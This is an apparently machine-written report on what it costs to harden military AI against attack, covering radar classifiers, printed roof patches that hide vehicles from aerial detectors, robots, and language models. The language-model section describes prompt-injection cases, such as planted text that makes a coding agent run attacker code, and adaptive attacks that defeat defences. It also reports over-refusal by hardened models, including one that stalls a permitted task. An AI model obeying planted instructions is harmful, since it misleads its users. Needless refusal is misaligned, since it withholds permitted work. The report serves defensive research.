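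In *FACTUAL*, a later study with funding from the US Army Research Lab, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) hardened a network without reducing its clean accuracy. The training set combined clean images, PGD-attacked images and images with simulated reflectors. They first trained the network to produce similar internal values for all images of the same vehicle type, attacked or not, and different values for other types, and then trained it to name the vehicles. The hardened network scored 99.7% on clean images and 94.4% across both attacks, while a standard network scored 99.6% and 44.5%. The 94.4% may be too high, because the PGD attack took only seven steps.

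The FACTUAL paper also lists results from an earlier comparison on MSTAR. Three other methods had clean accuracies between 92% and 95%, and ordinary adversarial training had only 60.5%. The 60.5% may be unreliable, because the listed accuracy under attack is exactly the same, which suggests a copying error or a failed training run. Peng and colleagues also lost only 1.6 points with ordinary adversarial training.

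### Why MSTAR may understate the loss

MSTAR is so easy that the small accuracy losses on it may not carry over to harder tasks. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated attacks on radar classifiers, trained five standard networks on it, and all of them scored between 98.8% and 99.7%. Each image contains a single vehicle, and in the standard version the test images show the same individual vehicles as the training images, from an angle only two degrees different. A network can therefore do well by learning what ten particular vehicles look like. In the field, it would have to recognise a T-72 tank that was not in its training images, perhaps with extra armour or half hidden by trees.

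When classes are this easy to tell apart, a network can classify nearly everything correctly without non-robust features. On a harder task, losing those features may lower its accuracy.

A small loss in percentage points can also be a large increase in errors. Training against PGD nearly doubled the error rate of Peng and colleagues' classifier, from 1.9% to 3.5%. If hardening increased errors by the same factor on a task where a standard model gets 10% wrong, clean accuracy would fall by more than 8 points. The factor might not stay the same, but the 1.6-point loss on MSTAR is a poor guide to the loss elsewhere.

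In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) hardened three networks on five classes from FUSAR-Ship, a collection of radar images of ships, using only 500 training images. The networks' accuracy was 45% to 55% on clean images and 39% to 42% under 20 steps of PGD. The paper gives no scores for standard versions of the networks, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy comes from hardening and how much from the difficulty of the task.

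The same networks did much better on MSTAR, but probably still lost more accuracy than Peng and colleagues' classifier. The hardened AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, scored 92.3% on clean images. A standard AlexNet scored 96.3% in Peng and colleagues' tests and 99.7% in *SAIPAS*. This suggests that hardening lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 4 to 7 points, although the studies trained their networks differently and *SAIPAS* also divided the images differently.

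### Compressing a hardened radar model

The larger networks that robustness tends to require may not fit on a satellite or small drone, so Wickramasinghe and colleagues harden a large network first and then shrink it:

1. For each channel, a group of weights that responds to one pattern, estimate how much computation or time the chip would save without it and how much the network's answers depend on it.
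2. Remove the channel with the highest ratio of savings to importance.
3. Attack the smaller network with 20 steps of PGD. If its robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of the original value, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1.
4. Choose one of the smaller networks saved along the way, give it ten more passes of adversarial training, and store its weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

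For a network that starts at 75.4% robust accuracy, the tolerance allows a fall to about 71.6%. The results on MSTAR were:

| Network | Size before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Robust accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 228.1 MB, 12.5 MB | 92.3%, 92.4% | 75.4%, 73.1% |
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 MB, 0.54 MB | 97.6%, 97.5% | 75.7%, 73.8% |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 MB, 0.18 MB | 94.8%, 94.1% | 83.8%, 82.5% |

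AlexNet became 18.3 times smaller, mostly because it was far larger than the task required. Removing channels made it 4.6 times smaller, and the 8-bit weights accounted for the remaining factor of four. Attn-CNN and Two-Stream, both designed for radar, became only 3.6 and 5.6 times smaller, but the compressed AlexNet was still more than 20 times the size of either.

Compression also made the networks faster. On a chip comparable to those made for use in space, a version of Attn-CNN compressed for speed took 3.3 milliseconds per image instead of 17.4. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.8%, slightly more than the 5% tolerance. The loss can exceed the tolerance because the method checks it on a small set of images, and only while removing channels.

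These results are encouraging for small drones, at least on narrow tasks. On CIFAR-10, small networks were much less robust than the leading large ones, but on MSTAR a hardened network of about half a megabyte was accurate on clean images and fairly robust to PGD. Such a small network may not be enough for a task with more vehicle types and more varied backgrounds.

### Printed patches on vehicle roofs

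An object detector has to find vehicles in a larger scene as well as classify them. It gives each possible vehicle a confidence score between 0 and 1, and operators typically ignore anything below 0.5. An attacker can hide a car by covering part of its roof with a printed pattern that lowers this score. The roof patches in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) measure about 119 by 84 centimetres.

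To design a patch, the attacker pastes it onto cars in aerial images and repeatedly adjusts its colours to lower the detector's highest confidence score. The procedure penalises unprintable colours, and it also penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because fine detail would blur when seen from the air. It varies the patch's size, angle and brightness so that the final design works under different conditions.

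A defender may have very few labelled images of the place where the detector will operate. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR* (unrelated to the radar method of the same name), had 780 training images from a camera above a side street. When they tried adversarial training, it was unstable and gave bad results in every test. They also cite a 36% fall in clean mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, for Zhang and Wang's 2019 method for adversarially training object detectors. That method was not specific to aerial images, so the fall may be different for them.

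Their own defence replaces adversarial training with two changes to the training images. It blacks out everything outside the boxes that mark the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the cars themselves, and it pastes a patch of random noise onto each car. The detector trains first on ordinary images and then on the altered ones. It finishes on a mixture that includes images with their backgrounds intact, because otherwise it starts to report cars where there is only background. The random noise requires no attack steps, so the method avoids the main source of extra computation in adversarial training.

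The average confidence scores for real cars were:

| Test | Ordinary training | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch designed against another detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Patch designed against the tested detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

On the familiar street, the defence lowered average confidence in unpatched cars by only 0.04, and confidence stayed well above the usual threshold. The defence also worked against a printed patch on a real car. The strongest attack that Wang, Lau and colleagues tried lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold, but the attacker had full knowledge of the defended detector.

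The loss was much larger in unfamiliar conditions. To test motion blur safely, the researchers used palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. The detector's confidence in unpatched cars was 0.30 lower with the defence than without it. The researchers suspect that a detector trained to rely on the cars themselves loses more confidence when blur changes how the cars look. This should concern a military buyer, because an acceptance test on familiar images could miss most of the loss.

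A patch may also be less effective than the fall in confidence scores implies. The patch designed against the ordinary detector lowered the detector's average confidence to 0.14, but average precision was still 0.95. Average precision depends on whether the detector ranks cars above everything else in the scene, not on whether they pass a fixed confidence threshold. An operator could therefore have found most of the patched cars by lowering the threshold, without retraining the detector. This would probably work less well on a battlefield, where new backgrounds would produce more false alarms than a single street that the detector had trained on.

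The defence also worked well on a collection of only 541 images from drone video of a car park. The detector's average confidence in unpatched cars was 0.90 with the defence and 0.94 without it. Under a patch designed against the detector being tested, average confidence was 0.71 with the defence and 0.43 without it.

### Moving patches from the screen to the field

The patch that works best in digital images may not work best outdoors. Woo and Lee compared roof patches with printed strips laid on the ground around a car. In digital images, the strips lowered the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average, and the roof patches lowered it by 72.6%.

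Outdoors, roof patches worked better than ground strips. On a side street filmed from about 40 metres up, roof patches reduced average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level, while ground strips reduced it to 43% for one car and 75% for another. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car and in view, whereas the effect of the strips depends on the camera angle, the surrounding ground and their exact position relative to the car. A developer who used only digital tests to choose which patches to train against might therefore have concentrated on the strips, which were less dangerous outdoors.

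Roof patches were more reliable in some places than in others. In a car park filmed by a drone at 60 metres, they cut the detector's confidence to between 21% and 75% of its usual level, depending on the car and the light. The evidence covers only three cars and one type of detector, and Woo and Lee credit the outdoor results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues.

An attacker may not need a carefully designed pattern. In the digital tests, a patch of random colours on car roofs reduced the detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, while an optimised patch reduced it to 6.0%. Much of the drop apparently came from covering a large part of the roof. This makes it more plausible that tyres on a bomber's wings could hinder detection, although the detector in the study had not trained on cars with anything on their roofs. With Wang, Lau and colleagues' defence, a random patch lowered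 average confidence only from 0.92 to 0.87.

Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, snow and fog while designing a patch makes it less effective, but their results are mixed. Roof patches designed with simulated weather lowered confidence by 53.8%, compared with 72.6% for patches designed without it. However, they reduced mean average precision to 4.1%, compared with 6.0%, so they were slightly more effective by that measure. A defender should not assume that patches designed for bad weather are weaker.

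### Robots

One wrong command from a model can send a robot into a wall, while several small mistakes in a row may have no effect. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) therefore tested a robot controlled by hardened networks, as well as the networks themselves. The robot was meant to follow a human operator from about a metre away. One network read the operator's gestures through a camera, and another steered by lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

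They trained the camera network against a one-step attack with budgets of up to two brightness levels, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10, and then tested the robot in seven scenarios:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Gesture mistakes that affected the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 level | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 levels | 71.9% | 18 |

With a budget of one level, the network lost 5.6 points of clean accuracy, but the robot made no more mistakes than before. With a budget of two levels, the robot made nine times as many mistakes.

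For the lidar network, Lechner and colleagues used a stricter method than ordinary adversarial training. It guarantees that the network will never drive the robot forward when the lidar readings meet certain conditions, such as showing an object within 20 centimetres. The standard network completed all seven scenarios, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Networks with the guarantee were immune to this attack but completed only five, four or none of the scenarios, depending on how strict the guarantee was. The networks with the two less strict guarantees failed only while the robot was driving forward, close to the situations that the guarantee covered.

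These results are weak evidence about how well better hardening methods would work. The camera network trained on only 1,825 images, and Lechner and colleagues adjusted only its last few layers. With the larger budget, it classified 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, so it had not fit even its training data. A network with more adjustable weights might have done better.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested that possibility by training 456 models on three robot tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers and newer training methods. In a driving simulator, a larger network and a transformer crashed less often than the original network when all three had trained against strong attacks, but no model drove safely at the largest attack budgets. The hardened models had trained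 only on summer and winter roads, and none could cope with autumn or night-time ones.

Lechner and colleagues concluded that the newer techniques helped, but that the loss of clean accuracy was still about ten times larger than the improvements. Their largest driving network had only 7.7 million weights, compared with hundreds of millions in the leading hardened image classifiers, so the experiment does not rule out better results from much larger models. But such models may be too slow for a small robot.

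Newer results on a related task are more favourable. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tries to protect models that work out where a photograph was taken by matching it to images of known places. A robot could use such a model to navigate without satellite signals. After three passes through the training data, ordinary adversarial training had already lowered two models' clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points. The paper's own method made them much more robust while lowering clean accuracy by less than 5 points, and 47.3% and 55.3% of their matches were correct under attack. Ordinary adversarial training eventually raised those figures to 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook the new method only after clean accuracy had fallen by at least 13 points.

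### From public tests to fielded systems

Public tests mostly score one image at a time, but a drone may see the same vehicle in hundreds of frames. If it classified three frames and accepted the majority answer, and the errors were independent, Peng and colleagues' standard radar classifier would be wrong about 0.1% of the time and their PGD-trained one about 0.4%. The loss of clean accuracy would shrink from 1.6 points to roughly a quarter of a point. An adversarial patch on the vehicle's roof would appear in every frame, so extra frames would help much less against an attack. Under these assumptions, adversarial training is more worthwhile than the single-image scores suggest.

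Real errors, however, are not fully independent. If fog or an unfamiliar paint scheme confuses a hardened model in one frame, it will probably confuse the model in the next. A fielded system may combine radar with infrared cameras or require a person to confirm the target, and either could catch a single model's mistakes. None of the public tests includes these safeguards or measures how many fewer targets the complete system would identify correctly after hardening.

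Outsiders are unlikely to settle the question soon. Wickramasinghe and colleagues say public radar images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and the data are sensitive. An army can test a hardened detector on its own images, with its own sensors and operators, but it has little reason to tell its rivals how much accuracy the detector lost.

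## What it costs to harden language models

Armed forces also use language models, which an enemy can try to fool with text. US Defense Department staff can use commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil, which had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). US forces also used language models in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

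Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a batch of web pages and captured documents, and one of them contains an instruction to leave certain units out. If the model obeys, the analyst gets a misleading summary and may never find out why. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a civilian case in which an attacker put instructions in the title of a report about a software project. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

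### Misuse by the user and text planted by an enemy

Much of the research on hardening language models concerns jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids, such as help with a chemical weapon. Planted text is a different attack, in which the user is honest but an adversary has put text in the documents the model reads. Only resistance to planted text is useful in combat. Resistance to jailbreaks protects the public from the user, and it could hinder military staff, who have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives and targets.

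How well a model resists an attack can depend on how the attack reaches it. In tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

### Attacking words or internal values

PGD relies on small changes, which are possible with an image's pixels but not with words, so an attack on the words themselves has to test many replacements. *LocalAlign* (2026) estimates that adversarial training with such a search would take about 31,928 processor-hours, roughly 6,400 times as much as ordinary fine-tuning, which took 2.5 hours on two processors.

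Developers can avoid the search by attacking numbers inside the model. A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and PGD can shift these numbers slightly. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) needed 20 passes through the model for each attack, compared with 2,570 for an earlier method that searched over words. Latent adversarial training shifts the values in the model's later layers instead. Those layers represent concepts more abstractly, so training there may have a more lasting effect, according to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026).

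The training objective has two parts. In slightly simplified notation, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y^+\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\right]$$

x is a harmful request, e(x) its embeddings, y⁻ a harmful answer and y⁺ a refusal. δ* is the change within the attacker's budget that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first part trains the model to prefer refusing even under that worst-case attack. In the second part, u is an ordinary request and v a good answer to it. α sets the balance between the two parts.

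The second part keeps the model useful. Xhonneux and colleagues recount that the developers of the word-based method found that without it, a model could do well in training by refusing everything. Harmless examples usually far outnumber harmful ones. Earlier latent adversarial training used 150,000 to 200,000 harmless examples and 500 to 4,500 harmful ones, according to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026).

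A real attacker has to write words, and a shifted embedding may not correspond to any word. Training on shifted embeddings still gave some protection against word-based attacks. For the model Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of one such attack from 87.5% to 17.5%. But it cut the success rate of a second attack, in which another language model keeps rephrasing the request, only from 90% to 77.5%.

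### Lost ability and wrongly refused requests

Xhonneux and colleagues measured the cost of resisting jailbreaks on five small models. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Wrongly refused requests were sometimes a much larger problem:

| Model and training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Success of rephrasing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
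| Phi-3-Mini, standard | 69.4% | 97.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, embedding attacks plus harmless examples | 67.3% | 65% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, embedding attacks, kept close to the original model | 67.2% | 90% | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B, standard | 60.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, word-based attacks | 61.7% | 42.5% | 60% |

The percentages are rough because there were only 40 harmless requests. These requests were phrased as commands, like the harmful ones used in training. The Zephyr model trained on word-based attacks refused to tell a story when ordered to, but when asked politely it agreed both to tell one and to explain bomb-making. It had apparently learned to recognise how a request was phrased instead of whether it was dangerous.

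The same model scored higher on MMLU than the standard one when the questions lacked the formatting that marks a chat with a user. When Xhonneux and colleagues added that formatting, the model refused 308 of 5,700 questions. A buyer who looked only at the first score would have concluded that hardening did not make the model less useful.

These models are small and old. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports better resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of usefulness, in tests that included wrongly refused requests. Developers' own reports on leading models are mixed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1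 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These reports do not isolate the effect of hardening, because each new model differs from the last in many other ways. A general improvement in ability could hide a loss caused by safety training.

### Training against planted text

To defend against planted text, the developer can use the same kind of objective, but with a preferred answer that does what the user asked and another that follows the planted instruction. The main risk is that the model then treats too much of what it reads as suspect.

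Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, found this problem in models hardened by two earlier methods. (One of the researchers works at the French defence ministry's AI agency.) In one example, a user authorised the model to change a password without further help. The change required a verification code that the model could retrieve with its tools. The original model fetched the code and finished the job, but the hardened one stopped and asked the user for it.

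Their own method has the original model invent tasks, solve them, and write hostile instructions to insert in the documents. It then trains a copy to give the same probabilities for each next word as the original gave without the hostile text. This resembles TRADES, except that the target is a frozen copy of the original model. Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in areas such as banking and travel:

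| Defence | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| SecAlign++, an earlier training method | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| PromptGuard 2, a separate filter | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |

Without an attack, SecAlign++ lowered the model's score by 7.2 points and RAISED lowered it by one. The difference was larger on AgentDyn, where outside documents also contain legitimate instructions that the model has to follow. SecAlign++ reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack from 61.7% to 45.6%, while RAISED reduced it to 60.0%. Military paperwork is full of legitimate instructions, so AgentDyn is probably the better guide to how much performance a headquarters would lose.

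The attack success rates are less reliable, because the attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) warns that near-zero rates on fixed tests do not hold once the attacker can adapt. Chen and colleagues used the SecAlign++ recipe to harden Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, and fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 2.2% of the time. When the attacker could make 800 attempts per task and learn from each, the rate was 78.8%, only slightly below the 81.3% for the undefended model. Image researchers had the same problem with weak tests before AutoAttack.

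Chen and colleagues therefore trained against adaptive attacks. For each training example:

1. A second language model proposes eight versions of the planted text.
2. The model in training responds to each, and a third model scores how far each response follows the planted instruction.
3. The second model uses the scores to improve its proposals, for 30 rounds or 240 attempts in all.
4. Training then uses the most successful version, and rewards the model for answering as the original would have answered the clean document.

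This took 18 hours on 16 processors for a model with 8 billion weights, or 288 processor-hours. The researchers then reused the attacks to harden Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight processors. The 800-attempt attack had an 8.8% success rate on AgentDojo. The hardened model's usefulness averaged 89.1% on six general tests, compared with 88.9% before hardening. Without attacks, it completed as many AgentDyn tasks as the original.

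This is the best evidence in this field that a model can gain robustness with almost no loss of ability and almost no extra computing. However, the 800-attempt test covered only 80 cases, so 8.8% means seven successes. SecAlign++ also reduced Qwen's ability much less than Gemma's, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model.

The method also depends on software labeling which text the model should trust. In a headquarters, the right label may be unclear, for instance when an allied unit forwards a message from someone else. Training a model to ignore planted instructions also doesn't protect it against false information, so an enemy could still plant a false report of a tank column.

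Large developers already use this kind of training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google generated strong attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 to handle them. To limit any loss of quality, Google kept the training answers as close as possible to what the model would have written anyway.

### Separate filters and their running costs

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter, a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. The model keeps its abilities, but the filter uses computing power on every request and may block harmless ones.

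Anthropic built filters to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant.

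The next version adds only about 1% to computing costs, according to Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the saving comes from screening in two stages. The first stage takes a weighted sum of values the language model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of conversations to a second classifier that needs more computation, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse.

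The new system refused 0.05% of live traffic. Most of the apparent improvement on the earlier rate of 0.38% may have come from changes other than the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own build of the older design refused only 0.073%. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the new system.

The extra computing needed to run a filter would matter most to a unit with a fixed amount of hardware. A computer that could process 1,000 reports an hour without a filter would process about 808 with the first version and 990 with the second. A hardened model takes no more computing to run than an unhardened model of the same size.

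Anthropic's figures concern misuse by users, so they don't measure the drawbacks of filtering text planted by an enemy. The best evidence here on those drawbacks is the PromptGuard 2 row in the AgentDojo table. The filter did not reduce the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack. Under attack, the model completed 42.9% of its tasks with the filter and 64.0% with no defence. The filter probably blocked useful text along with the hostile instructions. An enemy who could not take control of a filtered model might still be able to stop it from working.

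### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computation. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained, although the trend suggested that much larger hardened models might eventually give the defender the advantage. In the 2026 results for spam detectors, hardening larger models also took more computation.

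Training seems to matter more than size in resisting planted text. In a test with fixed but strong planted text, Chen and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model followed the text in 7.6% of cases and GPT-5.5 did so in 20.8%, although they estimate that GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred times larger. The comparison is rough because the two models ran in different software.

Another approach is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation per answer, without adversarially training them for the tasks. Many attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases their success rate approached zero, with some important exceptions.

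In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in smaller open models, but more reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see it. An enemy who plants a document will not normally see the model's reasoning. But hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because the researchers also describe attacks that extract it and attacks on models that use tools while they reason.

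Longer reasoning also works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helped most when a model was already fairly robust, for example because of adversarial training. A buyer who skipped the training to save money would therefore benefit less from longer reasoning, which would still add time and computing to every answer.

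Whether an attack succeeds can depend heavily on the model's task, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, planted text never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always have been enough, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Newer models do better, but an enemy who can post text online can make hundreds of attempts at almost no cost.

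## How often an opponent must attack before hardening pays

Whether hardening is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how many inputs the enemy attacks. Benchmarks cover only the cases in which the enemy attacks no images or all of them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Ian Goodfellow argues that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. He thinks developers should choose a model for the mixture of attacked and clean inputs they expect in use.

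### The break-even attack rate

If the enemy attacks a share q of the inputs, a model's overall accuracy is (1 − q) times its clean accuracy plus q times its robust accuracy. Compared with a standard model, a hardened one loses some clean accuracy, L, and gains some robust accuracy, G. It makes fewer errors overall when qG is larger than (1 − q)L. The two are equal at the break-even attack rate:

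$$q^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

The best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. The most robust hardened model scores 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% on attacked ones. If the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, hardening loses 5.9 points on clean images (L) and gains 75.28 points on attacked ones (G), so the break-even attack rate (q*) is about 7%, or one image in 14. When the opponent attacks 5% of 10,000 images, the standard model gets about 9,450 right and the hardened one about 9,270. At 10%, the standard model gets about 8,960 right and the hardened one about 9,180.

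On ImageNet, the best standard model scores 91.0% on clean images, while the most robust hardened model scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.12% on attacked ones. The hardened model's clean accuracy is 12.2 points lower, and q* is about 16%, or one image in six.

Assuming that a standard model scores zero under attack is reasonable. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) tested six standard versions of DINOv2, a family of image models, which classified 0.3% to 1.9% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack. Using 1.9% instead of zero would raise the ImageNet threshold by less than half a point.

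The choice of standard model affects the threshold much more. The threshold falls to about 3% against a standard WideResNet that scores 96.0% on CIFAR-10, and is about 6% against the median standard model on the ImageNet leaderboard. Better hardened models also lower it. Against the best standard models, the threshold is about 5% on CIFAR-10 with the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, and about 9% on ImageNet with AdvXL.

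*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) derives a similar rule from the simpler assumption that every attack succeeds against a standard model and fails against a hardened one. The break-even rate is then L/A, where A is the standard model's clean accuracy. This gives 6% for CIFAR-10 and 13% for ImageNet. Both figures are slightly too low because real hardened models still get many attacked images wrong.

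The same paper also includes the extra cost of training. If an error costs c, and the extra training costs D for each input that the model will ever classify, hardening pays when

$$c > \frac{D}{qA - L}$$

With the CIFAR-10 figures and a 10% attack rate, an error has to cost about 25 times D for hardening to be worthwhile. When a detector examines millions of video frames, the training cost per frame is so small that it hardly matters. It matters more when new camouflage forces frequent retraining.

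### When the real attack differs from the one in training

These thresholds apply when the enemy uses the kind of attack that the developer trained against. If it uses another kind, and hardening improves accuracy against that attack by only 10 points, the model still loses 5.9 points on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the break-even rate rises to 5.9/15.9, or about 37% of images. On ImageNet it rises to 55%.

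A gain of only 10 points is plausible. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) hardened a CIFAR-10 network against changes of up to four brightness levels per pixel, and it classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. When the attacker instead rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, the hardened network scored only about 9%, and a standard network scored 5.9%. Another attack limited the sum of all the changes, so it could alter a few pixels heavily. The hardened network scored about 19% against it, and the standard network scored zero. Hardening therefore gained about 3 points against rotation and shifting and 19 points against the other unfamiliar attack. If hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5.9 points, the opponent would have to attack about 66% of the time with the first attack,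 or 24% with the second, for hardening to break even.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that two kinds of robustness can be incompatible. They used a version of Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones. An attacker can reverse the weak features by changing each slightly, or reverse the reliable feature with one large change. A classifier that relies on the reliable feature resists only the first attack, and one that relies on the weak features resists only the second. No classifier does better than random guessing when its accuracy is averaged over the two attacks.

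The results for photographs are less extreme, and developers can train against several attacks at once. When the attacker could choose between pixel changes and rotations for each image, the network trained only on pixel changes scored 8.7%, while one trained on both scored 65.7%. The second network's score fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes. The computation for this kind of training grows in proportion to the number of attack types, as *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also notes. Fine-tuning an already hardened model takes less computation. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning made a model hardened against one attack robust to several.

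Too much training against one attack can reduce protection against others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, hardened networks on ImageNet-100 with different pixel budgets. They then tested them on six other attacks, including warping the image and adding simulated fog or snow. A score of 100 means that a network is as accurate as the best one trained against the attack in question:

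| Training budget (levels per pixel) | Clean accuracy | Score against pixel changes | Mean score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard model) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A budget of 4 levels tripled the score against unfamiliar attacks and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.8 points, so moderate hardening can be useful even when the developer guesses the wrong attack. Raising the budget from 4 to 32 levels lowered clean accuracy by another 13.1 points and made the network easier to fool with unfamiliar attacks. An army that doesn't know what the enemy will try should therefore prefer a small budget.

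Later results are mixed. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 hardened models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks. This test is harsh because a real enemy may not find the worst attack or be able to carry it out. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that deepfake detectors generalised better to unseen attacks after training on a wider range of attacks.

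In Peng and colleagues' tests on radar classifiers, the benefit of hardening depended on guessing the enemy's attack correctly. Training against reflectors lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy against a single reflector by 41.2, so the break-even attack rate was under 2%. Training against PGD gave no protection against a single reflector, so no attack rate would justify it if the enemy used only single reflectors.

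### Misses and false alarms

So far every error has cost the same, but missing a missile launcher is usually worse than sending a drone to look at a tractor. If an extra error on a clean input costs c₁ and an error on an attacked input costs c₂, the break-even rate satisfies

$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} = \frac{L}{G}\cdot\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

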